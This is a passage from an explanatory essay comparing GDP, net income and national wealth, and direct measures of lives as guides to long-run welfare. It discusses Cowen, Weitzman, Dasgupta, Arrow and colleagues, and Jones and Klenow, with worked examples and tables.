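This is strong evidence that GDP per person correlates with how well people, including children, live now, at least for the basics. The first draft, *Basically, economic growth is enough, and only economic growth is enough* (2022), had a longer title ending in "for the basics," and the claim needs that qualification. According to Devpolicy Blog's *Fewer adjectives, more focus on economic growth for development* (2022), which sets out Pritchett's position, more growth is unlikely to improve the basics much in countries as rich as Britain or Australia.

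The environmental elements missing from the index of basics matter more for later generations. Pritchett and Lewis report that countries' scores on emissions, including carbon dioxide and methane, get steadily worse as GDP per person rises. The index measures fairly well how today's children live, but it leaves out one of the main things they will pass on.

Distribution also makes a difference that GDP growth doesn't capture. Pritchett and Lewis estimate that in Brazil, one of the most unequal countries, 2 percent growth that favours the poor would improve the basics more than twice as much as the same growth shared evenly. They add that redistribution can't replace growth in a poor country, because the richest people in Pakistan have a lower predicted score than the poorest in Denmark. In a reply to their paper, Julia Corvalan accepts the link with growth but argues that GDP alone cannot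 show how people experience poverty or which of their problems is most pressing.

### Cowen's argument from compound growth

If the basics level off as countries get richer, a rich country needs some other reason to care about growth. The American economist Tyler Cowen offers one in the book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), which develops an argument that Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, had already set out. It rests on how far apart two growth rates leave a country after a century. A country that starts at $10,000 per person would get these incomes:

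| Growth rate | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | $12,800 | $16,400 | $27,000 |
| 2 percent a year | $16,400 | $26,900 | $72,400 |

Over a century, growth of 1 percent a year multiplies income by 2.7, and growth of 2 percent multiplies it by 7.2. Cowen calculates that with one extra percentage point of annual growth, a country becomes three times as rich as it would otherwise have been in about 110 years. If the United States had grown one point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was.

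Cowen uses these sums to get around a problem in comparing policies. Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way to add up the gains and losses. But almost everyone is better off in a society several times richer, so the benefits of a policy that leads there outweigh the harms, however we weigh the details. The argument also requires that we care about people a century from now about as much as people today. Cowen thinks we should, but many economists disagree.

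These calculations apply only to policies that raise the growth rate permanently. If a reform adds one point to growth for five years and then growth returns to its old rate, the country is about 5 percent richer a century later, not 168 percent. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2019), Cowen admits that economists know fairly well which policies damage growth but are much less certain which ones raise it significantly. The argument is therefore more useful for ruling out policies that damage growth than for choosing between plans to speed it up.

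Together, the table and the results of Pritchett and Lewis show that a middling country growing at 2 percent a year would take 50 years to reach a GDP per person of $27,000, where the basics are mostly in place. At 1 percent it would take 100 years, about two generations longer. Above $27,000, most of the further gain in income goes to other things.

Cowen concedes that someone who cares only about happiness has only modest reasons to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level. He thinks the case is much stronger for people who also value creativity, discovery and tolerance, which he expects richer societies to have more of. He also distrusts the surveys in which happiness levels off as income rises. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), he points out that Kenyans report being fairly satisfied with their health care, probably because they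 are used to a lower standard. Surveys also leave out everyone who died for lack of a medicine that a richer world would have invented.

### "Wealth Plus"

Cowen wants governments to maximise the growth of "Wealth Plus" rather than GDP as they now measure it. In the extracts from his book *Stubborn Attachments* on sive.rs, he defines Wealth Plus as the total value produced over a period, including leisure time, household production and environmental amenities as well as what GDP covers.

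GDP and Wealth Plus can differ a lot. If everyone works 3 percent longer, GDP rises by about 3 percent, but Wealth Plus hardly changes if people value an hour of leisure at roughly what an hour of work pays. Cowen gives the extreme case of an eighteen-hour working day, which might maximise measured GDP but would leave people worse off. Oulton similarly allows that GDP would grow more slowly if people chose to take the gains from better technology as free time, and he would still call the policy a success.

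Reviewers have found Wealth Plus hard to define. A Cato Institute review says "Income Plus" would be a better name, since wealth is a stock and Cowen is describing a flow. Another review, Comment's *The Elusive Common Good*, criticizes Cowen for repeatedly adding attributes to the concept. No statistical office publishes Wealth Plus, so anyone who follows Cowen's advice must substitute GDP or estimate the missing parts. Cowen defends growth in living standards, broadly understood. His argument supports GDP only to the extent that GDP and living standards grow together, and he thinks they can diverge.

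### The practical case

GDP may be the best measure available, even if it is imperfect. Statistical offices publish it every quarter and follow the same rules in most countries, and estimates for many countries go back more than a century. MoneyWeek's *In defence of GDP, the much-maligned measure of growth* adds that governments need such a figure to plan taxes and borrowing, which a survey of people's feelings can't provide. For a question about life in 2080, the long, comparable record matters much more than the quarterly timing, because it lets researchers check past GDP against the living standards of the generation that followed.

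GDP is also harder to manipulate than an index that combines different aspects of life, because somebody has to choose the index's weights. Suppose country A scores 60 for health and 90 for schooling, and country B scores 75 and 70. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 72.5. If health counts for 70 percent, B leads by 73.5 to 69. A government could improve its ranking by changing the weights, without improving health or schooling. GDP uses prices as weights, and no office sets prices to make a country look better, although they do reflect who has money to spend.

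In *GDP Is Good, Actually*, Lincicome (2026) concedes that authoritarian governments have a strong incentive to falsify GDP, and that the figure can mislead in oil states and tax havens. He adds that American tariffs distorted the quarterly figures in 2025, when imports surged and then collapsed.

The most general practical argument is that GDP measures the means to pay for whatever else people value. A country can't run good hospitals or schools without an economy that can support them. In ICLE's *The Only Number that Really Matters*, the economist Brian Albrecht compares Bhutan, whose king put "gross national happiness" ahead of GDP in 1972, with South Korea, which put growth first. Bhutan is still one of the poorer countries in the world and ranks near the bottom for GDP per person. Yet by Albrecht's own figures, life expectancy there rose from 51 to 73 years, which is about the world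 average. Bhutan evidently spent its small means on health to good effect, and GDP measures only the means.

Lincicome also argues that GDP understates progress, because price indices miss much of the value of new products. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics would cure today. The economists Philip Trammell and Charles Jones therefore estimated living standards from how much money people demand to accept risks to their lives. Lincicome reports that American living standards have risen five- to sevenfold since 1940 by this method, but have only doubled by a method based on GDP. The doubling is presumably an estimate of well-being derived from GDP, since GDP per person itself nearly tripled between 1959 and 2007 alone. If the larger estimate is right, GDP has understated how much life improved for past generations. It could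 still understate or overstate the welfare of future ones, since the past gains came from inventions and the threats to later generations include depletion and pollution.

### Comparison, cause and duration

Most of the evidence for GDP compares countries at a single time. Applying it to the future means assuming that a country that grows will come to resemble countries that are already rich. Pritchett and Lewis chose to compare countries because ten or twenty years of growth moves a country only a short way along the range between the poorest and the richest. They also report that in Pritchett's earlier work on child mortality, changes over 50 or 100 years matched the pattern across countries almost exactly. South Korea and Ghana, for example, had similar GDP per person in 1960, but South Korea has since reached $41,000 and a basics score of almost 100, while Ghana has reached $5,300 and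 a score of 46.

Using GDP to choose policies also requires that growth cause the gains. Pritchett (2024) calls the link between GDP and well-being "a fact, but not a theorem," and Pritchett and Lewis do not test causation. They rely on the theory that people with more money buy more food, shelter and medicine, and they note that many of the basics are things people consume, which are unlikely to cause growth. These are reasons to doubt that the basics cause GDP, but something else could still cause both. For example, a competent government may run good clinics and also attract investment.

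Comparisons within a country partly address this problem, because its regions share many laws and institutions. Lincicome cites the economist Adam Ozimek, who found that American metropolitan areas with a higher GDP per person, adjusted for living costs, have higher real incomes, more jobs and fewer single-parent households. But families with good job prospects may move to richer cities and take their advantages with them. Pritchett and Lewis themselves warn that not every policy that raises GDP improves welfare. Studies that follow children as their country's economy grows test more directly whether growth improves welfare.

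Cowen's argument also depends on growth lasting, while the evidence on the basics does not. A child who survives because the country was rich enough for clean water has gained even if the economy later shrinks. But most of the gains from a century of faster growth come near the end. Cowen calls this the weakest point of the book, because the large future benefits may never arrive if progress tends to reverse. In the 2018 interview on Conversations with Tyler, he used a 63 percent chance of progress as an illustration and argued that this chance would still dominate the calculation.

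Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked why we should then try to speed growth up instead of making sure that it doesn't end. Cowen answered that the rule is to maximise *sustainable* growth, and that growth and stability usually go together, since a poor country is easier to conquer. He gives the Shah of Iran as an exception. The Shah's rapid modernisation produced high growth for some years and then a revolution, after which the economy did poorly. Judged by GDP, Iran would have looked like a success during the boom. Following Cowen's rule therefore requires knowing whether growth can continue, which GDP per person does not measure.

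## The case for net income and national wealth

A family with $1 million invested at 4 percent can spend $40,000 a year forever. If it spends $50,000 instead, it lives better for some years, but its fortune shrinks and its children inherit less. In 1933 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl used this idea to define income as the most that people can consume without reducing their wealth. GDP does not fit this definition because it does not subtract the value of the assets that a country wears out or uses up in production.

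Output can grow for years while the assets behind it shrink, and a government that watches only GDP won't notice until output falls. *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts* (Dasgupta 2008) treats this as the one deep problem with gross product as a measure of well-being. Other complaints have simpler remedies. To allow for inequality, for instance, statisticians could give a dollar of a poor household's income more weight than a dollar of a rich one's. Economists have tried to provide an earlier warning of shrinking assets, either by correcting the income figure or by measuring wealth itself.

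### Weitzman's theorem

Net product is consumption plus the value of net investment, which is what a country adds to its capital after allowing for wear and depletion. In *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, Weitzman (1976) showed that, under certain conditions, a year's net product equals the constant annual consumption that, if sustained forever, would be worth as much as the consumption people will actually have from then on.

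Suppose a country consumes $80 billion this year, its consumption will grow by 1 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The present value of the whole path is 80 / (0.04 − 0.01), or $2,667 billion. A constant yearly amount with the same present value is 4 percent of that, or $106.7 billion. If the theorem holds, net product this year is also $106.7 billion, so net investment is $26.7 billion. A statistician could then value the future path without forecasting it, by measuring only this year's consumption and net investment.

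Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, a teaching note, derives the result from what the year's net investment earns. With the same numbers, the argument goes like this:

1. The country's capital grows by its net investment, which is worth 26.7.
2. Investors can earn 4 percent elsewhere, so they will hold the new capital only if it also brings them 4 percent, partly as rent and partly as a rise in its price. That comes to 1.07 a year.
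3. Firms have already divided their capital so that the last machine earns the same whether it makes bread or other machines. The new capital therefore raises output by its rent, wherever it goes. Together with the change in the price of investment goods, this raises net product by the full 1.07.
4. Since 1.07 is 1 percent of 106.7, net product grows at the same rate as consumption, and the same calculation works again the next year.

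If *Y* is net product, *C* is consumption and *ρ* is the discount rate, then *Y* changes each year by *ρ*(*Y* − *C*). Solving this equation for all future years gives *Y* as *ρ* times the present value of all consumption from now on. If consumption will never grow, the country needs no net investment, and net product equals consumption. Growth in consumption requires capital to grow first, so net product is then higher than consumption today.

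The 106.7 is an average over the future, and the country may not be able to consume that much every year. Heal and Kriström (2001), in *National Income in Dynamic Economies*, make this point against writers who call such an average a sustainable level. In the example, consumption stays below 106.7 for almost 29 years and then rises above it. To consume 106.7 immediately, the country would have to turn its machine builders into bakers, and it would probably get less than 26.7 of extra bread. The figure also depends on the discount rate. At 6 percent, the same path is equivalent to a constant 96 a year.

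The theorem requires that people value each extra dollar of consumption equally, however much they already have. It also requires that markets are competitive, that prices reflect every cost, including damage to nature, and that population is constant. Finally, nothing outside the accounts, such as new technology that nobody paid for, can make the economy more productive.

### Two countries with the same GDP

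The two invented countries below have the same GDP and the same wear on buildings and machines. Country A saves more, while Country B consumes more and uses up natural resources. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 80 | 100 |
| Investment | 40 | 20 |
| GDP | 120 | 120 |
| Wear on buildings and machines | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Net product without depletion | 106.7 | 106.7 |
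| Depletion of natural resources | 0 | 10 |
| Net product | 106.7 | 96.7 |
| Net product minus consumption | +26.7 | −3.3 |

The two countries have the same GDP, and the same net product if depletion is left out. People in Country B live better now, and their net investment in buildings and machines is positive, at 6.7. But subtracting the 10 of depletion puts net product below consumption, so by Lindahl's definition Country B is living beyond its income.

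Weitzman's theorem implies that Country B's future consumption is worth the same as a constant 96.7 a year. If that consumption changes at a steady rate, it has to fall by about 0.14 percent a year. Country A's consumption overtakes Country B's after about 20 years, and after 50 years it is 132, compared with 93 in Country B. Nobody in either country would notice much difference from one year to the next, but the grandchildren in Country A consume about 40 percent more than those in Country B.

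The result for Country B depends on the value of the resource. If the depletion were worth 5 instead of 10, net product would be 101.7, and consumption would be within the country's income. The case for net income therefore depends on how accurately statisticians price what a country uses up.

### Hartwick's rule

The economist John Hartwick showed in 1977 that a country can keep consumption constant while running down an exhaustible resource, provided that it always invests the full value of the depletion in buildings and machines. Economists call this Hartwick's rule. Country B's net investment in produced capital is 6.7 and its depletion is 10, so to follow the rule it would have to invest another 3.3 and cut its consumption to 96.7.

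Hartwick's rule is related to a 1974 result by Robert Solow, who worked out the conditions under which an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource, without technical progress, can keep consumption above zero forever. If machines cannot replace enough of the resource, no constant level of consumption will last, whatever the country invests. Dasgupta therefore endorses a warning by the Norwegian economist Geir Asheim that Hartwick's rule describes a sustainable path but not how a country can get onto one. A government that invests its oil revenue for one year, at that year's market prices, has not secured constant consumption for its citizens' grandchildren. Those prices may be too low if buyers and sellers have not foreseen how scarce oil will become.

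### The wealth theorem and genuine saving

Weitzman's theorem links future welfare to income. *Net national product, wealth, and social well-being* (Dasgupta and Mäler, 2000) uses wealth instead. Weitzman had assumed that an economy was on its best possible path, and Dasgupta and the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler did not want to make that assumption.

The argument begins with *V*, the present value of the well-being that people will have from now on. What people can consume in future depends on the assets they start with, such as machines, skills, forests and oil, and on how they and their governments will use them. Suppose an economist has a forecast of that use, however wasteful it may be. Then *V* depends on today's stocks of assets, and the economist can ask how much *V* would rise if the country had one more unit of any of them. That amount is the asset's shadow price. When the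 stocks change over a year, the change in *V* is approximately

change in *V* = *p*₁ × change in asset 1 + *p*₂ × change in asset 2 + …

where each *p* is a shadow price. The present value of well-being therefore rises exactly when the changes in all the assets, valued at their shadow prices, add up to more than zero.

Genuine saving is this sum for one year, which equals the change in a country's comprehensive wealth at constant shadow prices. The economist Kirk Hamilton coined the term in 1994. Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012) prefer "comprehensive investment" in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*. In the two-country example, genuine saving is +26.7 in Country A and −3.3 in Country B, if the resource's market price equals its shadow price and no other assets change. Counting more assets can change the sign. For example, if Country B's schools also raised its people's skills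 by an amount worth 6, its genuine saving would be +2.7.

Dasgupta shows that this test agrees with Lindahl's. Comprehensive wealth grows if and only if consumption is below net product, provided that net product includes the changes in all assets at their shadow prices. Whether a country is preserving its wealth therefore depends on how its net product compares with its consumption in the same year. A high net product alone is not enough, since Country B could double its output and still consume more than its net product.

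Measuring changes in wealth at constant prices also matters, because rising prices can hide depletion. If a country's oil reserves fall from 100 to 95 barrels while the price rises from $20 to $25, their market value rises from $2,000 to $2,375, even though the country has lost five barrels worth $100 at the old price. The higher price doesn't make the world as a whole richer, because buyers lose what owners gain. But part of an exporter's gain is real, because foreigners pay it. Arrow and colleagues therefore add such gains for oil exporters and subtract the matching losses for importers. Venezuela's gains came to $322 billion between 1995 and 2000, and without them its comprehensive investment of $262 billion would have been negative.

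Dasgupta also applies the theorem to policies, showing that a small project raises the present value of well-being if and only if it raises comprehensive wealth. Suppose a road would bring benefits with a present value of 50, use labour and materials worth 30, and destroy a wetland with a shadow price of 25. The road would reduce wealth by 5, so the government should not build it. GDP cannot provide this test because it includes the construction work and the traffic but not the loss of the wetland. This is a considerable advantage of wealth as a policy guide, but the result follows from how Dasgupta defines shadow prices, so the test is only as reliable as the estimates of those prices.

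### Where shadow prices come from

Wetlands and extra years of life have no market price. Even where an asset has a market, the price may be wrong, as in a fishery that is open to every boat. Each crew catches what it can before the others do, and the price of fish does not include the cost of depleting the breeding stock. In such cases an asset can have a positive market price and a negative shadow price. Economists therefore have to estimate shadow prices, as Arrow and colleagues do for the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela between 1995 and 2000.

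The value of a barrel of oil in the ground can be estimated as the average world price, $20.21, minus the cost of extraction. Extraction cost $17.73 a barrel in the United States and $4.34 in Venezuela, so a barrel in the ground was worth $2.48 in the United States and $15.87 in Venezuela. The United States extracted 14.6 billion barrels in the period and lost $36 billion of wealth, while Venezuela extracted 6 billion barrels and lost $96 billion. GDP includes the extraction in both countries but does not subtract the lost wealth, which was far greater per barrel in Venezuela.

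To value skills, they assume that each extra year of schooling raises what a worker can produce by about 9 percent, and they value the result at the wages people can expect to earn over the rest of their working lives. An earlier paper, from 2004, by Arrow and another group measured skills by public spending on education, which would miss differences in the quality of teaching.

Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues estimate the worth of health from the value that people put on small risks to their own lives, which economists infer from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. On this basis, health was worth more than twice as much as all other assets together, so its growth largely determined the growth of total wealth. Venezuela's wealth per person fell unless the calculation included the rise in life expectancy. In a later note, they argue that health is worth something quite different from the consumption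 it makes possible. Still, it is uncomfortable that studies of pay in dangerous jobs can determine whether a country appears sustainable.

Accounting for climate damage is complicated because one country's emissions harm people in others. Suppose a country emits 100 of the world's 1,000 tons of carbon, and each ton does $50 of damage, $1 of it to that country. Hamilton and a colleague charged each country for the worldwide damage from its own emissions, here $5,000. Arrow and colleagues instead charge it for the damage it suffers from everybody's emissions, here $1,000. Their method is right for judging the prospects of the country's own children, but it also means that a country can raise its genuine saving by an activity that does most of its harm to children elsewhere.

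Dasgupta points out that a good shadow price would be very high for a forest or fishery close to the size below which it can no longer renew itself. One more ton of fish left in the sea may then save the whole stock, so even a small catch would appear as a large loss of wealth. Market prices would show this only if everyone in the market knew how close the threshold was. The calculation for the five countries treats most resources as if they had no threshold and values depletion at current prices, which may be far too low for a resource that is about to collapse.

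### Samuelson's objection to income

In 1961 the economist Paul Samuelson concluded that no measure of current income could show how well off people were over time, and that only something like wealth could. He was pessimistic about measuring wealth because there is "so much 'futurity' in any welfare evaluation" (quoted in Asheim 2006, *Can NNP be used for welfare comparisons?*). Weitzman's theorem was partly an answer to Samuelson. It implied that a statistician could learn about wealth from current income, without forecasting.

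Later work has mostly supported Samuelson about income but shown that he was too pessimistic about wealth. The change in a country's assets this year, valued at the right prices, equals the present value of all the later changes in its consumption, so statisticians do not have to list each of those changes. Net income is a less reliable guide. Suppose a flood destroys machines worth 5, and in the same year geologists find oil worth 8 that nobody will pump for decades, so wealth rises by 3. The lost machines would have earned 4 percent, while the oil earns nothing in the ground, so net product at constant prices falls by 0.2. Heal and Kriström conclude that only changes in wealth always have the same sign as changes in welfare.

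The *growth* of net product can mislead in the same way. Asheim gives the example of an economy that uses machines and an exhaustible resource. Suppose that in one year it adds machines worth 10 and uses up oil worth 10.5. Genuine saving is −0.5, so the present value of well-being is falling. Yet the new machines produce an extra 0.4 next year, and the loss of the oil does not reduce output as long as some is left. Net product at constant prices therefore grows by 0.4 after well-being has begun to decline in present value.

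The error comes from holding prices constant. As oil gets scarcer, its shadow price rises by 4 percent a year, so the same depletion costs 0.42 more the next year, and the true change in net product is 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02. Asheim's remedy is to divide the money value of net product by an index of consumer prices only, which removes general inflation but keeps the rising cost of depletion. Statisticians more often use a price index for the whole net product, including investment, which cancels out that rising cost and so hides the fall in net product.

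### Does the economy have to be on its best path?

Weitzman's proof assumes that an economy makes the best possible use of its resources. Dasgupta thinks this is a particularly bad assumption for environmental accounts, because it implies that every natural asset is traded in a market at the right price. If that were true, there would be little need for a special account of nature. He also objects to the assumption that an extra dollar is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, which contradicts both how people save and most people's views about inequality.

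In reply, Weitzman observed that well-being, like temperature, has no natural unit. In *Linearised Hamiltonian as comprehensive NDP* (2000), he proposed a scale on which today's well-being equals today's consumption in dollars and one more dollar adds one unit. Net product then equals the constant level of well-being that is worth as much as the actual path, even if extra dollars matter less to the rich. Dasgupta answers that comparing this year with next year requires a single scale, but Weitzman's method works only if the economist resets the scale each year.

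Weitzman (2001), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Welfare Accounting*, offered a stronger defence of using income. He argued that Samuelson's wealth measures are remote from anything people can observe, whereas incomes and prices are in the statistics. He then proved that the difference in the present value of well-being between two economies can be calculated from their current incomes plus consumer surplus, which is the difference between what people would be willing to pay for their purchases and what they actually pay. The result holds only if both economies are on their optimal paths, their people have the same tastes, and the accounts include every kind of investment. Weitzman conceded that real accounts leave some investment out.

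The wealth theorem holds even if an economy is neither on its best path nor efficient, which is an advantage because most countries have overfished seas, badly run schools or corrupt ministries. Asheim proves a version that also works without discounting well-being at a constant rate. However, shadow prices are much harder to find without assuming efficiency. They equal market prices in a well-run economy, but otherwise depend on the economist's forecast of how badly people will use each asset for decades to come.

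Arrow and colleagues deal with this by using market prices for most assets and correcting them where markets are known to fail, so their practice is closer to Weitzman's assumption than their theory is. They also criticise the World Bank for estimating total wealth from a forecast in which consumption grows at a constant rate, because that assumes the sustainability that the estimate should test. The criticism is fair, but a shadow price depends on a forecast too. Using market prices leaves the forecasting to investors, who may not look further ahead than the next generation.

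### What a positive figure leaves open

John Pezzey, an environmental economist, argued in 2004 that genuine saving is a one-sided test, because a negative figure is a warning of unsustainability but a positive one does not guarantee sustainability. The Norwegian government's *Indicators of welfare improvement and sustainability* accepts that the indicator is imperfect if sustainability means being able to maintain the present level of well-being forever.

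Negative saving means that the average of future well-being, with the near future weighted more heavily, is below today's level, so some later generation must be worse off than people are now. If the country is on its best possible path, it cannot avoid this, because keeping well-being at today's level forever would be better, and the country would be doing that if it could. In a badly run country, negative saving shows only where present policies lead, and better policies might still prevent the decline.

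Positive saving means that the average of future well-being is above today's level, but well-being can still collapse later. Suppose well-being is 100 now, will be 120 for the next fifty years, and will then fall to 60 forever. At a discount rate of 4 percent the average is about 112, so the accounts would show positive saving today, although everyone born after the fall would live at half the level of the boom. The boom-and-decline path in the opening section has the same shape.

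Defenders of genuine saving can reply that statisticians would repeat the test every year. In the example, saving would turn negative as soon as well-being reached 120, because average well-being in the years ahead would then be below 120. That warning would come almost fifty years before the fall, while GDP might show no sign of it. But the warning depends on somebody having foreseen the fall and included it in the shadow prices. Arrow and colleagues themselves stress that a country can pass the test for a period and still be unable to pass it indefinitely, because resources are scarce or other assets cannot replace them.

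### Technical progress and population

Net product as Weitzman defined it leaves out any growth that comes from better methods and ideas that nobody has paid for. Weitzman and Löfgren (1997), in *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable*, estimated how large the omission was. They assumed that progress works as if each worker became more productive at a constant rate *g*. Net product then has to rise by the fraction

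*g*(1 − *ρk*) / (*ρ* − *g*)

where *k* is the ratio of all capital, including skills and natural resources, to net product. For the United States they took *ρ* as 4 percent, *g* as 1.5 percent and *k* as 8. The formula gives 0.015 × 0.68 / 0.025, or about 41 percent.

A correction of that size would raise Country B's 96.7 to 136, far above its consumption of 100, and make depletion of 10 seem minor. But the correction is very sensitive to the assumed rate of progress, *g*. It is 10 percent if *g* is 0.5 percent and 113 percent if *g* is 2.5 percent. Weitzman and Löfgren suggest that long-run sustainability may depend largely on projections of technical progress. If so, net income is a cautious estimate of what later generations can have when it excludes such a projection, and mostly reflects the forecaster's opinion when it includes one.

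Arrow and colleagues instead add past productivity growth to the growth of wealth. They also subtract population growth, because wealth per person falls in a country whose wealth grows by 1 percent a year while its population grows by 2 percent. This table shows their results for 1995 to 2000 in percent per year, before they include health.

| Country | Growth of wealth | Population growth | Productivity growth | Adjusted growth of wealth per person | Growth of GDP per person |
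|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.39 | 1.17 | 1.48 | 1.70 | 2.93 |
| China | 3.86 | 0.94 | 2.71 | 5.63 | 7.60 |
| Brazil | 1.49 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| India | 2.60 | 1.74 | 1.84 | 2.70 | 3.99 |
| Venezuela | 1.15 | 1.98 | −2.12 | −2.94 | −1.20 |

Total wealth grew in all five countries, but wealth per person fell slightly in Brazil and fell further in Venezuela. Once productivity growth is added, it accounts for most of the American increase. GDP per person grew faster, or fell more slowly, than adjusted wealth per person in every country, but the two measures rank the countries in the same order. For these countries and years, GDP would have correctly shown which were gaining, but not by how much.

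Both adjustments have weaknesses. Productivity growth is the part of output growth that measured inputs do not explain. If farmers raise their harvests by draining groundwater that nobody measures, the extra grain looks like technical progress, and the productivity adjustment counts the depletion as a gain in wealth instead of a loss.

The population adjustment is correct only under strong conditions. Arrow and colleagues judge a path by the average well-being of everyone who lives on it, so an extra person with a good life adds nothing unless that life is better than the average. They also assume that the economy works the same way at any size if assets per person are the same. Nature often doesn't work this way, since the growth of a fish stock depends on the total number of fish, not the number per person.

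### What the official accounts have adopted

Official statisticians have accepted part of the case for net income. The 2025 System of National Accounts makes growth in net domestic product (NDP) the preferred measure of economic growth, though GDP stays in the accounts. It also treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, like the wear on machines. Under the 2008 edition, depletion reduced the assets on a country's balance sheet but not its net product, and was recorded in the same account as earthquake losses. The new treatment of depletion lowers Country B's NDP from 106.7 to 96.7.

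The UN Statistical Commission endorsed the revision in March 2025, and the international organisations behind it want countries to switch around 2029 or 2030. Until then, most published figures for NDP will not subtract depletion. Comparable accounts for many countries will probably not exist until after 2030.

The gap between GDP and NDP is 11 percent of GDP in Country A and 19 percent in Country B, both within Kroese's range of 10 to 20 percent for the average country. If the gap stays a constant share of GDP, both measures grow at the same rate, so switching to NDP changes measured growth mainly in countries where wear or depletion is rising faster than output.

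NDP is also harder to measure than GDP, because statisticians can't directly observe how much value machines lose. They estimate it from each machine's price and an assumed lifetime. If Country A's machines lose value 25 percent faster than assumed, its NDP is 103.3 instead of 106.7. Statistical offices in different countries assume different lifetimes for similar assets. GDP avoids this problem because it doesn't subtract the lost value.

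NDP under the new standard is still much narrower than the net product in Weitzman's theorem. Depletion covers resources that have an owner and a market value, such as oil, minerals, timber and some fish stocks. It does not cover the loss of clean air, a stable climate, or a wetland that nobody could sell. Teaching counts as consumption rather than investment, and health is missing, although it was the largest asset in the calculation by Arrow and colleagues. The standard encourages separate accounts for some of these items but does not include them in the headline figure.

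Like GDP, NDP includes income that goes to foreigners, such as the dividends of a foreign company that owns a country's mines. Net national income leaves out these payments and adds the income residents earn abroad, so it is the better figure to compare with consumption in Lindahl's test.

Asheim's objection applies to treating growth as the preferred use of NDP. National accountants usually measure growth at constant prices for both consumption and investment. By that method, a country that is replacing scarce oil with machines can show positive growth after its wealth has started to fall. A statistical office could publish a more useful figure from the same accounts by subtracting consumption from net national income each year. For Country B, this figure would be −3.3 in a year when its GDP might well be growing.

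## The case for measuring people's lives directly

National wealth, like GDP, is a means to a good life. Advocates of measuring lives directly hold that welfare is what happens to people, including whether babies are healthy, whether children learn to read, whether a woman can walk home safely at night, and whether people are satisfied with how they live. Doctors, schools and survey interviewers can observe these things, so nobody has to infer them from output or estimate a shadow price. A separate set of figures tracks what the country passes on to future generations, so that a decline shows up even in a year when people are living well.

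Richer countries tend to be healthier and better schooled, but a government can't tell from that pattern whether its own people's lives are improving. According to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, median GDP per person in Northern America grew by about a quarter in the first two decades of this century. Yet healthy life expectancy there, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health, stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the COVID-19 pandemic. Direct measures can also capture gains that GDP misses, such as the improvement in children's health from the imported vaccines in the earlier example.

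### From the Human Development Index to the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report

The UN Development Programme published the first Human Development Index in 1990. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq devised it with the help of Amartya Sen, who argued that income matters because of what it allows people to do and be. Statisticians scored each country's income, life expectancy and education from 0 to 1 and, in the original version, averaged the scores. A country with 0.6 for income, 0.9 for life expectancy and 0.6 for education had an index of 0.7.

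The index gives its three parts equal weight. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, attributes this choice to an old rule of thumb that weights should be equal unless there is a reason to make them unequal. The index also omits the state of the soil, climate and debts a country leaves behind.

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on the limits of GDP. Its 2009 report urged governments to shift the emphasis from measuring production to measuring well-being, and to assess separately whether that well-being could last. It compared combining the two to adding a car's speed to the fuel left in its tank and showing the total on one dial, which would be useless to the driver. The commission still left room for single-number indices of present well-being, and asked statistical offices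 to publish the data others would need to build several different ones. *Beyond GDP* (Stiglitz, Fitoussi and Durand, 2018), a follow-up for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, again recommended dashboards, which show several indicators side by side.

### France and the United States in Jones and Klenow's index

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, take their weights from the way economists usually model people's choices, whereas the Human Development Index has no theory behind its weights. They imagine a person who is about to live a whole life in some country without knowing who he will be. He may be rich or poor, may work long or short hours, and may die young. They call him Rawls, after the philosopher John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment. A country's score is the share of American consumption at which Rawls would be indifferent between living in the United States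 and living in that country.

In the simplest version of the model, Rawls's expected well-being over a lifetime is

*e* × (*ū* + log *c* + *v*(*ℓ*) − *σ*²/2)

where *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v*(*ℓ*) is the value of time outside paid work, and *σ* measures how unequal consumption is. Because of the logarithm, an extra $1,000 is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and this is also why inequality lowers the score. If half the people consume 50 and half consume 150, the average is 100, but Rawls would do just as well in a country where everyone consumed 87.

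The constant *ū* sets the value of a year of life. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the life of a forty-year-old American is worth about $6 million, or some 170 years of what such a person consumes. These are the figures for the two countries in 2005:

| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 100 | 67 |
| Consumption per person, including public services (US = 100) | 100 | 60 |
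| Life expectancy at birth | 77 years | 80 years |
| Hours of paid work per person per year | 877 | 535 |
| Inequality of consumption (*σ*) | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Jones and Klenow's score (US = 100) | 100 | 92 |

France scores 60 on consumption alone. Longer lives, more free time and less inequality each add roughly 10 points, bringing its score to 92. French lives are only about 4 percent longer, but this adds that much because a year of life is worth several times a year's consumption in the model.

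The full calculation uses household surveys from 13 countries, and Jones and Klenow made a rougher one for 152. The scores have a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, which supports the defenders of GDP, but the median gap between the two measures in the 13 countries is about 35 percent. The gap is widest where lives are short. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being*, a summary of the research, Botswana and South Africa had about 20 percent of American income, but AIDS and high inequality put their scores below 5 percent of the American level. GDP is therefore a good way to tell poor countries from rich ones, but a much less reliable way to compare countries with similar incomes.

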